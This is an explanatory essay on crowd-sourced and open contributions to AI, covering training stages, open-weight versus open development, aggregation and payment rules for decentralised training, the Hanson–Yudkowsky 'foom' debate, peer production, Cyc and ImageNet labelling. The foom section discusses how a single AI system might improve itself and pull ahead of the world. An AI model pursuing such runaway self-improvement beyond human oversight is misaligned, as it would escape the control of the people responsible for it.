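# Improving AI through open and crowd-sourced contributions, and the limits for capability and safety

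## What can people contribute to an AI system, and who decides what is kept?

Open participation in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside the organising group can contribute to an AI system. They may be volunteers, paid workers, academics or ordinary users, and they contribute things such as recordings of their voices, code, complaints and time on their graphics cards. An organiser combines these contributions into one result, such as a dataset, a model or a list of faults to repair. Such projects began well before today's chatbots, with public databases of everyday facts. By 2026 they included training large language models, which read and write text, over ordinary internet connections.

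### How developers make a model

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training process sets these numbers, rather than a person setting them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides the making of a system into stages that often overlap.

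Developers and data workers first collect text, images or audio, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pretraining, software runs the model through billions or trillions of these examples. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and after each error the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Researchers track progress with the validation loss, which is the prediction error on text held back from training (lower is better). Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

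In post-training, developers shape the base model's behavior. They may train it further on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and receives a reward or a penalty. Sometimes the reward comes from human judgments of which answers are better. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Developers then add other software to the model, such as filters, web access and planning tools. A system that uses such tools to carry out a task in several steps is called an agent. After release, developers gather feedback from users and update the system.

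Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the interest in pooling contributions comes from people who can't afford that but have something useful to offer.

### What outsiders can give

People can contribute facts, recordings and labels at the data stage. *CI for better AI*, an overview of collective intelligence by the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes Common Voice, a project of the software non-profit Mozilla. Volunteers read sentences aloud through a website, and their recordings form an open dataset covering many languages and accents. Many people have labelled data without much thought by solving reCAPTCHA puzzles, which ask website visitors to prove they are human.

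Post-training needs judgments, and users can supply them as preferences by clicking on the better of two chatbot replies. Many thousands of these clicks can steer reinforcement learning. People can also write tasks that a computer can score, such as programming problems with tests. Little of this material is public. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, names the shortage of good public data for reinforcement learning as one of the main obstacles for Marin, a laboratory that began at Stanford University in 2024 and builds language models in full public view.

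People can contribute computing power both to train a model and to run it. In Petals, a network for running large models, each volunteer loads part of a model onto a home graphics card and connects to people who hold the other parts. Together they can run a model too large for any one of their machines. A model with 70 billion parameters runs at up to six tokens (word fragments) a second.

Other contributors bring ideas about training. Marin invites anyone to try a new architecture, training algorithm, dataset or evaluation. People can also share trained parts of a model. Once a model works as an agent, they can write reusable skills for it, which are packages of instructions that others install from a public registry.

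People can also report faults after a system is released. iNaturalist, a social network for nature lovers, uses a model to suggest which species a photograph shows. According to Nesta's overview, users can flag a wrong suggestion and enter the right name, and the correction feeds back into the model. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each fault they find, and recruit "red teams" to look for faults in a system by attacking it.

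Finally, people can say how a system ought to behave. In a citizens' jury, a small group of members of the public hears evidence, deliberates and gives recommendations, which may not be binding. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein arranged public participation on a ladder of eight rungs, with manipulation at the bottom, consultation in the middle and citizen control at the top. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, used that ladder as background for interviews with nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. They concluded that participation in commercial laboratories gave participants no power to decide anything. Twelve interviews, held between September 2022 and January 2023, are a small and ageing sample, but no contribution on this list by itself gives people a say over the system.

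### Four arrangements that people confuse

News reports and company announcements use "open" and "community" for projects that have little in common. Four of them need keeping apart.

| Arrangement | Who trains the model | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from a company | The company, in private | Download, run and alter the finished weights |
| Open development | A core team, in public | Inspect data, code and experiments, and propose changes |
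| Training on volunteers' machines | Machine owners, under an organiser's rules | Supply computing power |
| Company product improved by feedback | The company, in private | Use the product and report or correct errors |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not require the developer to release training data or to have used outside contributions. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, trained its Inkling 2 Small itself and first offered it with closed weights. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company planned to publish the weights a week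 later, after outside safety testing. The most powerful open-weight models of mid-2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, are also company products. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls such releases "open distribution", because users can run the model but cannot see what went into it.

Marin is the most complete example of open development. It publishes its weights, intermediate checkpoints, data recipe and code, and it records experiments on public pages while they are still running. Its largest model, with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Anyone could follow the work and make suggestions, but few people built the model. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the full-time staff at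 ten, and credits one engineer with leading the model's design and another with finding most of the training data. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model had only one full-time employee. All the full-time engineers now work for a non-profit, Open Athena, and a foundation donated the computing for the large run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

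Volunteers can also contribute computing power by letting a model train on their machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model for which outsiders supplied the computing power, while the organisers chose the architecture and prepared the training data. Describing a model as "trained on volunteers' machines" can overstate the volunteers' share. Partway through Pluralis's public training run of an 8-billion-parameter model in 2026, the company's dashboard showed that Pluralis itself was supplying 92% of the computing power.

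A project can fall under two headings. Marin and Covenant both publish their weights, so their models are also open-weight models. However, most of the models that people download were not developed through a public process.

### Rules for keeping and rejecting

Some contributions are wrong, some repeat or contradict each other, and a few may be sabotage. Every scheme therefore needs an aggregation rule, which combines many contributions into one result by accepting, weighting or rejecting them. Most of what follows about capability and safety depends on this rule, because it determines what knowledge from the crowd reaches the system and in what form.

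A vote is the most familiar rule, and the votes need not count equally. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025), some participants submit trained models and others, the validators, score them. Each validator puts down a stake, a deposit of money. If validators with stakes s₁ to sₘ give a model the scores r₁ to rₘ, its final score is

(s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₘrₘ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

Suppose two validators with a stake of 1 each score a model at 0.2, and a third with a stake of 8 scores it at 0.9. A plain average would be 0.43, but weighting by stake gives 0.76 because the third validator's score counts for more than the other two combined. The designers reason that people with more to lose will judge more carefully. That may be true, but the weighting also lets people buy influence.

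An automatic test can select contributions without relying on people's opinions. In the Covenant run, each participant trained a copy of the model on an assigned portion of the data and sent back an update, which is roughly the difference between the old weights and the new ones. A validator program took a sample of participants, applied each update to the model and measured whether the prediction error fell. It then compared the update's effect on the participant's assigned data with its effect on other data. An honest update should help most on the data the participant trained on, so the validator gave a negative score to any update that helped more on other data, which suggested copying from another participant. The validator chose the best-scoring participants for each round. The system scaled their updates against the median size, so that one very large update couldn't dominate, and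 averaged them into the shared model.

In other projects, a person decides what to keep. Under Marin's guidelines, a contributor first describes the proposed experiment on a public page and predicts its outcome. The contributor then writes the code, runs a very small version as a check and estimates the cost of the full experiment. A reviewer looks at the code and the result of the check, and the full experiment runs only if the reviewer approves. Review can catch problems that no test measures, such as a badly framed question, but it is slow and requires a good deal of trust in the reviewer.

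Payment schemes affect what people choose to contribute. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier network in which participants each trained a whole model and the best one took the entire reward. This encouraged participants to hoard their models, so the redesign pays each contributor to a single shared model instead. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for decentralised training, divides a fixed pool in proportion to each participant's measured contribution multiplied by a tier factor. Two participants with equal contributions and tier factors of 2 and 1 would receive 60 and 30 from a pool of 90. The difficulty is in measuring contributions. *MAGNET* scores data by how far it lowers the prediction error on held-back text, but it scores computing by the number of training steps times the size of the model, so computing earns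 credit even if it doesn't improve the model.

Real projects mix these rules. Covenant combines a test with payment, and Marin a test with a reviewer.

How much a scheme must rely on its rule for accepting contributions depends on who may take part. Some schemes admit only approved members, as did INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two earlier models that participants trained over the internet. An organiser who knows the members can question them, expel a cheat or enforce a contract, but also turns away useful strangers. Covenant was permissionless, meaning open to anyone who followed the rules, though in practice participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A permissionless scheme has to judge the contribution itself, since a name on an account proves little. One party can open a thousand accounts and pose as a thousand contributors, which is known as a Sybil attack,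 so such schemes rarely rely on one vote per account. Marin falls between the two approaches, since strangers may propose anything but need approval to start a large run.

### Success for capability and for safety

A pooled project might claim success on capability by three very different standards: contributions improved the system, the result matches a similar model from a single laboratory, or it matches a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Feuer places Marin's Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from October 2026, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That comparison excludes larger models and closed ones. The Decentralization Research Center, a policy group, argues in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) that alternatives to the big laboratories do not need to match the frontier to be worth having, though it accepts that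 training at frontier scale remains concentrated.

Safety has other requirements: corrupt contributions must be kept out, dangerous faults must be found and repaired, safeguards must survive release, and someone must be accountable for the system when those safeguards fail. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026), Nvidia, Meta and more than twenty other companies argue that openness allows rigorous evaluation and red teaming, and object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. Access makes outside testing possible, but it does not ensure that anyone carries out the tests or that a repair reaches the copies people have already downloaded.

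A project can improve an AI system's capability or its safety without improving the other, largely because an aggregation rule selects for whatever it measures. Covenant's validator measured prediction error. After pretraining, Lidin and colleagues compared the model with others on seven benchmarks of school science, common sense and academic knowledge, but a model could do well on all seven and still readily help a user commit a crime. In Douglas County in the United States, social workers who handle child welfare cases receive risk scores from an algorithm, and Nesta describes how they began to interpret those scores as a team before acting on them. A team can catch a misleading score before it harms a family, but this doesn't make the algorithm more accurate.

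## Why might many contributors outdo one laboratory?

A single laboratory can plan its work, pay its staff and keep the parts of its model consistent. A project that relies on outsiders has to find them, check what they send and fit it together, so it gains from them only if their extra knowledge and labour outweigh this added work. Much of the theory on this question is older than large language models.

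In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Their blog posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A good part of the dispute was about whether separate AI projects could use each other's improvements. If they could, the whole field would tend to advance together; otherwise, a project that found a faster way to improve would keep the gains to itself.

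### Hanson's case for sharing

Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He used this to explain what happened to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few people understood so early where computing was going, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

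His argument about AI has four steps:

1. How well a system performs depends mostly on its content, meaning its many small, separable features, and much less on its architecture, the few design choices that everything else rests on.
2. Content builds up through small additions, and developers add to it faster when they have more to start from.
3. A new technology first appears in many incompatible forms and then settles on a common one. AI developers will therefore come to share standards, and a part made for one system will fit others.
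4. Developers who can use each other's additions collect more of them than any one developer could make alone.

If these premises hold, the AI industry as a whole might grow very fast, but one project would rarely get far ahead of the others. In "Shared AI Wins", the post that gives the argument its name, Hanson wrote that loners who start from scratch seldom beat established groups with common standards. He also advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate to favour whatever narrows the gaps between competitors, including shared standards and information leaks.

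The fourth step goes back to a mailing-list message by Hanson (2006), *Two draft papers*. He wrote that when knowledge accumulates in small compatible pieces, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. Members of a species share genes and people share ideas through language, so what one family or small group discovers is usually minor beside what it receives from everyone else. Hanson granted that ideas move far more easily within one head than between heads. But most innovation still draws on many people's ideas, so an isolated AI would need an enormous advantage to outdo everyone else.

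Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 developers each make one improvement a year and share it, and that each can use a tenth of what the others make. Each then gains about 101 improvements a year, so a developer working in isolation would have to be about a hundred times as productive to keep up. However, a laboratory that reads everything the others publish, and publishes nothing itself, gains the same hundred improvements plus its own. Hanson's argument is therefore much weaker against today's closed laboratories, which build on published work, than against a loner who starts from scratch.

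Hanson thought the disagreement came down to the first step, the power of architecture. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough for a takeover. In AI research he mostly saw old architectural ideas rearranged, in systems that had too little content.

### Yudkowsky's case for one project pulling ahead

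Yudkowsky thought AI systems would be poor trading partners. His reasoning ran as follows:

1. Separate systems store what they learn in different internal terms. Even two copies of the same program, if each learned about apples by itself, would need a common language before they could exchange what they knew. Different designs make the problem much worse.
2. It is easier to give a system raw data and let it learn for itself than to translate another system's knowledge, and cheaper computing makes relearning easier still.
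3. Improvements to code meet the same barrier. A system can alter its own program more easily than it can adapt the alteration to somebody else's.
4. Systems clever enough to understand and adapt each other's improvements could already do AI research. Rapid self-improvement would probably have begun before sharing became easy.
5. A system that can do AI research can use each improvement to find the next. Because the gains stay inside it, they compound there.

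He supported the first two steps by noting that in 2008 a programmer could obtain a database of chess games, but not a package of learned chess knowledge to plug into a new program. Hanson replied that visionaries in a young field always take incompatible approaches, and that developers of commercial software try much harder to match standards.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later described local and distributed takeoffs as two extremes. He compared the distributed case to economic growth, where China was growing faster than Australia because it could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. He compared the local case to human evolution, where our ancestors kept drawing further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

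In the extreme local takeoff, a few leading projects keep their research secret and use incompatible designs. One of them finds an algorithm that the others lack, and a late surge in ability turns a seven-day lead into a gap the others cannot close. In the extreme distributed takeoff, many projects use similar designs, and most of each system's improvement comes from outside it. Inventors earn more by selling an improvement widely than by keeping it to themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that these features need not occur together. For instance, laboratories could use similar designs and still keep their improvements secret.

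Yudkowsky conceded that a distributed takeoff was at least conceivable. He was persuaded by Hanson's argument about standards and by open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms. He still expected a local takeoff, chiefly because he thought the returns from self-improvement would be very large. In his most extreme example, a simple trick gives its finder overwhelming power within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, however freely everyone has shared until then. Sharing holds a leader back only if the steps are small enough for others to follow. Yudkowsky also did not think a distributed takeoff would be safe for people, since AI systems might trade improvements that human brains could not absorb.

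### How the predictions fared

Developers converged on a common design, as Hanson's third step predicted. Most now use neural networks, and most language models use one kind of network, the transformer. A better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text. About fifteen years after the debate, one reader scored the book's predictions. Hanson won clearly on whether developers would share algorithms and learned content, and scored slightly higher overall. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, a huge database of everyday facts entered by hand, which Hanson had thought promising.

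It is harder to judge whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about the importance of content. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, outplayed its predecessors without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good architecture does not need centuries of accumulated human skill. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They seem the better guide to systems that must deal with the world, because Go has fixed rules and lets a program generate unlimited practice by playing itself. If so, Hanson was right that AI needed a great deal of inherited content, though most of it came from text that people had written for other purposes.

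Other readers disputed the verdict on learned content. Some thought Yudkowsky had won this point, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch and discard what the old ones learned. One doubted that anyone could easily take two language models, each with a fact the other lacked, and give both facts to both. Defenders of the verdict pointed out that developers reuse trained image and text models for new tasks, join language models to vision models, and train small models on the written answers of large ones. They also cited cases where averaging two models' weights had worked. The doubters answered that averaging requires models to share a starting point and their early training, which rules out most pairs of large models.

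These readers were partly talking about different operations. Copying a whole model and training it further is easy if its weights are public, which supports Hanson's view. Transferring what one model has learned into another, separately trained model is still difficult, as Yudkowsky expected. A crowd can divide up work on ideas and code without solving that problem, but its members can't build a model by each training a piece in private and then stacking the pieces.

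Hanson has since added evidence about the size of advances. In his *Foom Update*, he observed that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and called this weak evidence against a runaway leader. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also argued that if a few giant discoveries drove a field, a few papers would collect an unusual share of its citations, and he knew of no field where that was so. In a post on the lumpiness of recent AI progress, he said an exceptional pattern of citations in machine learning could change his mind. Citations are an indirect measure, since researchers can't cite a method that a company keeps secret. A close race among a few rich companies would also fit Hanson's view that nobody runs away with the lead, but it would not be evidence about what volunteers can do.

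### Which work a crowd can divide

Hanson had in mind developers with customers and products. Whether thousands of part-time contributors can do comparable work depends on how well the work divides. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler took up this question in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), when volunteers were already writing the Linux operating system. He called their way of working commons-based peer production and argued that its main advantage is matching people to tasks. A manager has to guess who would do a job well, whereas volunteers know their own talents and free hours and can choose for themselves. Some choose badly, so a project also needs a way to weed out poor work.

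Benkler thought peer production would thrive under three conditions:

- **Separable tasks.** People can make the parts independently, at different times, without waiting for each other.
- **Small tasks.** Most parts are small enough for someone with little time or enthusiasm to finish one, though a range of sizes helps.
- **Cheap integration.** The project can check contributions and combine them at low cost.

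A project in which volunteers mapped craters on Mars met all three conditions. The volunteers worked in sessions of about five minutes, and together they did a job that would normally occupy full-time scientists. Benkler thought novels would be hard to write this way, because readers expect the chapters to belong together.

Crowds are especially good at finding faults in software. In *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay that draws on Linux, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and programmers, someone will soon identify almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Linus Torvalds, who began Linux, replied that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

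Raymond gave two reasons why having many people look for bugs helps. First, they have to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to each other. A hundred of them need a hundred lines of communication, while a hundred people who all consult each other need 4,950. Second, they use the program in different ways. If each tester has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a particular fault, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand testers hits it. Extra testers add almost nothing if they all run the same test.

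Eric Raymond's evidence for his claim that many reviewers will find nearly every bug was weaker than his reasoning. He argued that hidden bugs would have brought Linux down if the claim were false, but one successful project cannot separate the effect of many reviewers from that of Linus Torvalds's skill. The claim also assumes that somebody can fix what others find. A programmer can often trace a software bug to particular lines and rewrite them, but a language model's bad answer may depend on millions of weights at once.

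Small tasks attract contributors but may not account for most of the work. Nielsen (2009), in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, cited an estimate that the number of open-source contributions containing *l* lines of code is proportional to *l*⁻¹·¹³. Under that formula, if no contribution exceeded 1,000 lines, one-line changes would make up about a fifth of all contributions but only 0.2% of the lines. Changes of more than 100 lines, also about a fifth of contributions, would supply 87% of the lines. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, and Nielsen suspected that small contributions keep up momentum and morale. Still, a project with many contributors can depend on only a few of them.

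Nielsen was responding to the mathematician Tim Gowers, who had asked whether a crowd could solve a problem that does not split into subtasks. Gowers was hopeful because a larger group is more likely to include someone who has the lucky idea, and because different people know different tricks. He proposed a public forum for short, half-formed thoughts, hoping that a big idea would break down into a sequence of small ones. Designing a better way to train a model is more like solving this kind of problem than like mapping craters. It takes some hard thinking, but a stranger who knows that an idea has already failed elsewhere can save a team weeks.

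### Why weights are the hard case

A dataset meets Benkler's conditions most easily. In a speech dataset, for example, each volunteer can record a sentence independently in less than a minute, and the organiser can simply add it to the collection. Checking a recording takes more work than adding it, but several people can judge the same one and outvote a careless answer. The organiser can also delete a bad recording later, as long as nobody has trained a model on it.

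A training program is partly suited to work by many contributors. Programmers can work on the data loader and the learning algorithm separately, and a useful change may be one line long. But ordinary tests only show whether the program still runs. Checking whether it trains a better model requires a training run, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Two changes that each save a tenth of the computing may also save less than a fifth together if both remove the same waste. Open projects have found real improvements this way, but each serious test requires expensive machines.

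Model weights are hard to improve through many separate contributions, for three reasons. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so contributors can't work whenever they like and send in the results later. The same weights also serve many purposes, so an update that improves a model's answers about medicine can change its answers about law. Finally, reviewers can't tell what an update will do by reading a billion changed numbers, as they might with ten lines of code. They have to test the updated model, which detects only what the tests cover.

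Another obstacle to combining separately trained models is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a network has two internal units. Each multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The network then adds the two outputs. If the first unit's weights are 1 and 1, and the second's are −1 and −1, the first unit passes on positive numbers and the second passes on negative ones, so the network returns whatever number it receives.

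Suppose another person trains a network that does the same job, but with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks position by position turns every weight into zero, because each 1 is averaged with a −1. The combined network returns zero for every input, although both originals worked perfectly. Large networks have a vast number of equivalent arrangements like these, and nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same one.

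Contributors can reduce this problem by starting from the same weights and combining their updates before the copies drift too far apart. Covenant's participants did this repeatedly, and people who merge finished models usually choose ones derived from the same original model. But the contributors then have to keep to a shared timetable and own powerful machines, which demands far more of them than spending five minutes marking craters. A crowd can much more easily supply data and ideas for training, while a small group with the hardware trains the weights.

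### Who pays for a free model?

Even if contributors can solve all the technical problems, they still have to pay for the training run. Once they publish the weights, anyone can use the model without helping to pay for it. A company that charges for access can hope to recover its costs and so afford a larger run next time. This is the old objection that nobody will invest in a shared resource if other people take the benefits.

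This difficulty does not directly affect Hanson's argument, because his developers could sell improvements to each other as well as give them away. It does affect Benkler's, which relies on volunteers. He answered that people work for enjoyment, reputation and other rewards besides money, and that small tasks require very little motivation. In an earlier draft of *Coase's Penguin*, he even said that peer production is limited by how a good divides and the cost of integrating the parts, rather than by the good's total cost.

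That answer works better for labour than for computing. Benkler himself tied the advantages of peer production to cheap, widely owned equipment, such as the desktop computer a Linux programmer already has. If 100,000 people equally split the $300 million cost of training a leading AI system, each would owe $3,000, and paying that takes much more enthusiasm than spending an evening labelling pictures.

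Payment could motivate more people to contribute, and some decentralised networks do reward those who supply computing power. But Benkler warned that money can drive out other motives. Volunteers may also become resentful and stop contributing if whoever combines their work keeps the value of the result. A network that pays in proportion to contributions avoids some of that resentment, but it then needs income, which is difficult to get if the product is free.

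Companies often fund open software out of self-interest. They may sell services that depend on it, hope that outsiders will improve it, or want to weaken a rival. Giving away a good version of what a competitor sells or keeps secret reduces that competitor's advantage. Some engineers explain Facebook's release of its AI frameworks as an attack on Google's plan to be better at AI than anyone else. Volunteers have also written machine-learning libraries, but they lack the resources to keep up with PyTorch, which Facebook developed.

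The same motives can lead a company to publish a model's weights, so high costs need not make free models disappear. They do suggest that the most expensive ones will come from companies, governments and foundations rather than from their users. A sponsor can also stop releasing models. Outsiders would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but they couldn't produce the next one unless someone else paid for the computing.

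## Can the public supply the data and judgments a model learns from?

Data is the part of an AI system that a crowd can most easily supply, and people were collecting it from strangers on the internet more than twenty years before ChatGPT. The early projects asked for facts, while later ones asked for labels on photographs, and then for conversations and opinions about which chatbot answer was better. These projects often attracted many contributors, but it was harder to tell whether the contributions were correct, and harder still to get a computer to use them well.

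### Databases of common sense

Everyone knows that dew is wet and that people are younger than their mothers, so writers seldom mention such facts. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the hand-built database on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed, to give computers this kind of knowledge. Lenat's staff wrote each fact in a formal logical language, and a program called an inference engine combined the facts to deduce new ones. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay in which Yuxi Liu estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions, which works out to nearly $7 each.

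Two projects that opened to the public in 2000 tried to collect the same knowledge from volunteers. Open Mind Common Sense, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked visitors to its website for plain English sentences. Zuckerman (2005) reported in *Push Singh at Push 2005* that by June 2005 it had over 750,000 items from roughly 16,000 users, or about 47 each. Havasi, one of the project's founders, writes in *Open Mind Common Sense* that the final English collection had over a million sentences.

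The other project, Mindpixel, collected statements that were either true or false. Its founder, Chris McKinstry, promised contributors 20 shares in his company for each submission. He also made them check each other's entries, because he expected an open website to fill with garbage otherwise. *Like Minds* (Kushner, 2008) reports that Mindpixel received roughly 1.5 million submissions, while McKinstry thought a digital mind would need about a billion. He never found a commercial partner, and the project closed in 2005. David Stork, who worked on Open Mind, thought people would not volunteer if their work made somebody else rich. Benkler later raised a similar worry about payment.

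The volunteers' facts were of mixed value. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation of Open Mind in which judges rated about 47% of the statements as general knowledge and 16% as specific facts, such as Eritrea being part of Africa. Still, people did better than the automatic methods of the time. In 2014, researchers looked up what is made of wood in a crowd-built database, and the top answers included paper, tables, chairs and pencils. Answers from a program that had extracted facts from web pages included "the pieces" and "this one".

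None of these databases gave a computer general reasoning. Ordinary sentences leave out the conditions under which they hold. ConceptNet, a network of concepts that researchers built from Open Mind's sentences, recorded that cakes can be in ovens and that people eat cakes, but it had no way to record that these don't happen at the same time. It used the word "cook" for both a person and an activity. It also linked both cooks and cakes to satisfying hunger, so a robot relying on it to make dinner might treat a cook as food. Fixing these problems requires a consistent treatment of time, place and purpose, which volunteers typing single sentences into a web form could not produce.

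Cyc's experts did draw such distinctions. But they divided their knowledge into more than 20,000 separate contexts, some of them almost empty, and outside researchers found the result very hard to use. Three decades into the project, its owners had not published a systematic evaluation, so it is difficult to say how much common sense Cyc had. Paying experts made the knowledge consistent, but this wasn't enough either. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

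Push Singh, who led Open Mind, wrote to McKinstry in 2002 that large datasets helped, but "we're still missing the right learning component", which now looks like the best diagnosis. Neural networks later supplied that component, though they needed far more text than any volunteer project had collected. A million ten-word sentences contain ten million words, while Marin's largest model trained on 18 trillion tokens, over a million times as much.

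*Volunteers Created the Web* proposed in 2005 to search web pages for common sense, treating the pages' writers as unintentional volunteers. Language models acquired most of their everyday knowledge in roughly this way, so in that sense the public supplied the data without being asked.

Curated facts still have some defenders. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that language models produce plausible statements that may be wrong, whereas a system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They wanted to combine the two. A fact database would then be useful for checking a model's answers, a much smaller job than the one Lenat, Singh and McKinstry had in mind.

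### A million labelled photographs

ImageNet required much less of its contributors. It is a collection of photographs sorted under nouns from WordNet, an English lexical database. Its organisers searched the web for each noun in several languages. To remove the pictures that did not match, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at a set of pictures with a definition and mark the ones that contained the object.

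*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how several workers judged each picture, with more workers for harder categories. At least ten people voted on a first sample of pictures from a category, which showed how reliable a given level of agreement was. For the remaining pictures, the system collected votes until it reached a set level of confidence. Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five people, far more than confirming that it showed a cat of any kind.

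The best-known part of the collection has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training pictures. It was the basis of a yearly competition, which a deep neural network won by a wide margin in 2012. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how that result drew attention across industry and universities. The book also counts ImageNet's labelling as what the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call "ghost work", the paid human labour behind systems that appear automatic. ImageNet shows that a crowd's judgments can advance AI a great deal, although this crowd was made up of paid strangers following a tightly designed procedure.

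Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Earlier checks had given the organisers good reason to think the labels were accurate. Independent checkers found that 99.7% of the pictures they sampled matched their labels, and a hand check of 1,500 test pictures turned up only five errors.

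Much of the difference probably arises because the workers confirmed or rejected a label that came from a web search, rather than choosing the best of 1,000 labels for a picture. One picture in the validation set carried the label "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert can hardly distinguish from the viper. Ten workers who compared this photograph with a description of the viper would probably all have accepted the label. The new labels will contain mistakes too, since the seven people who made them were not wildlife experts either.

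*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, but correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models in its two case studies, one of them ImageNet. Wrong labels affect newer kinds of model more. In the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, the scores of multimodal language models, which handle both pictures and text, rose by five or six percentage points, while models trained directly on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. The most likely explanation is that these models had learned the labellers' habits along with the objects.

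Wrong labels also become more concentrated when researchers build a harder test from an old one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs are mislabelled, and a good model misidentifies 50 of the others. If researchers keep only the photographs where the model's answer differs from the label, about half of them will be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of difficult images, have wrong labels. Careless crowd labelling is therefore a bigger problem in test sets than in training data.

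### What a vote can and cannot correct

ImageNet relied on an old piece of mathematics, which is worth working through because most schemes for pooling judgments depend on it. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p* = 0.7, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

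Five mediocre labellers are thus as good as one who is right 84% of the time, and twenty-five would reach about 98%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof of the general result, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters rises from one odd number to the next, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The effect reverses on questions so hard that each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of five voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

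The majority's chance of being right varies widely around the 84% average, depending on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this chance as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*) when the majority wins by *d* votes. For five labellers who are each right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7), the chances are:

| Split | How often it occurs | Chance the majority is right |
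|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 93% |
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 99% |

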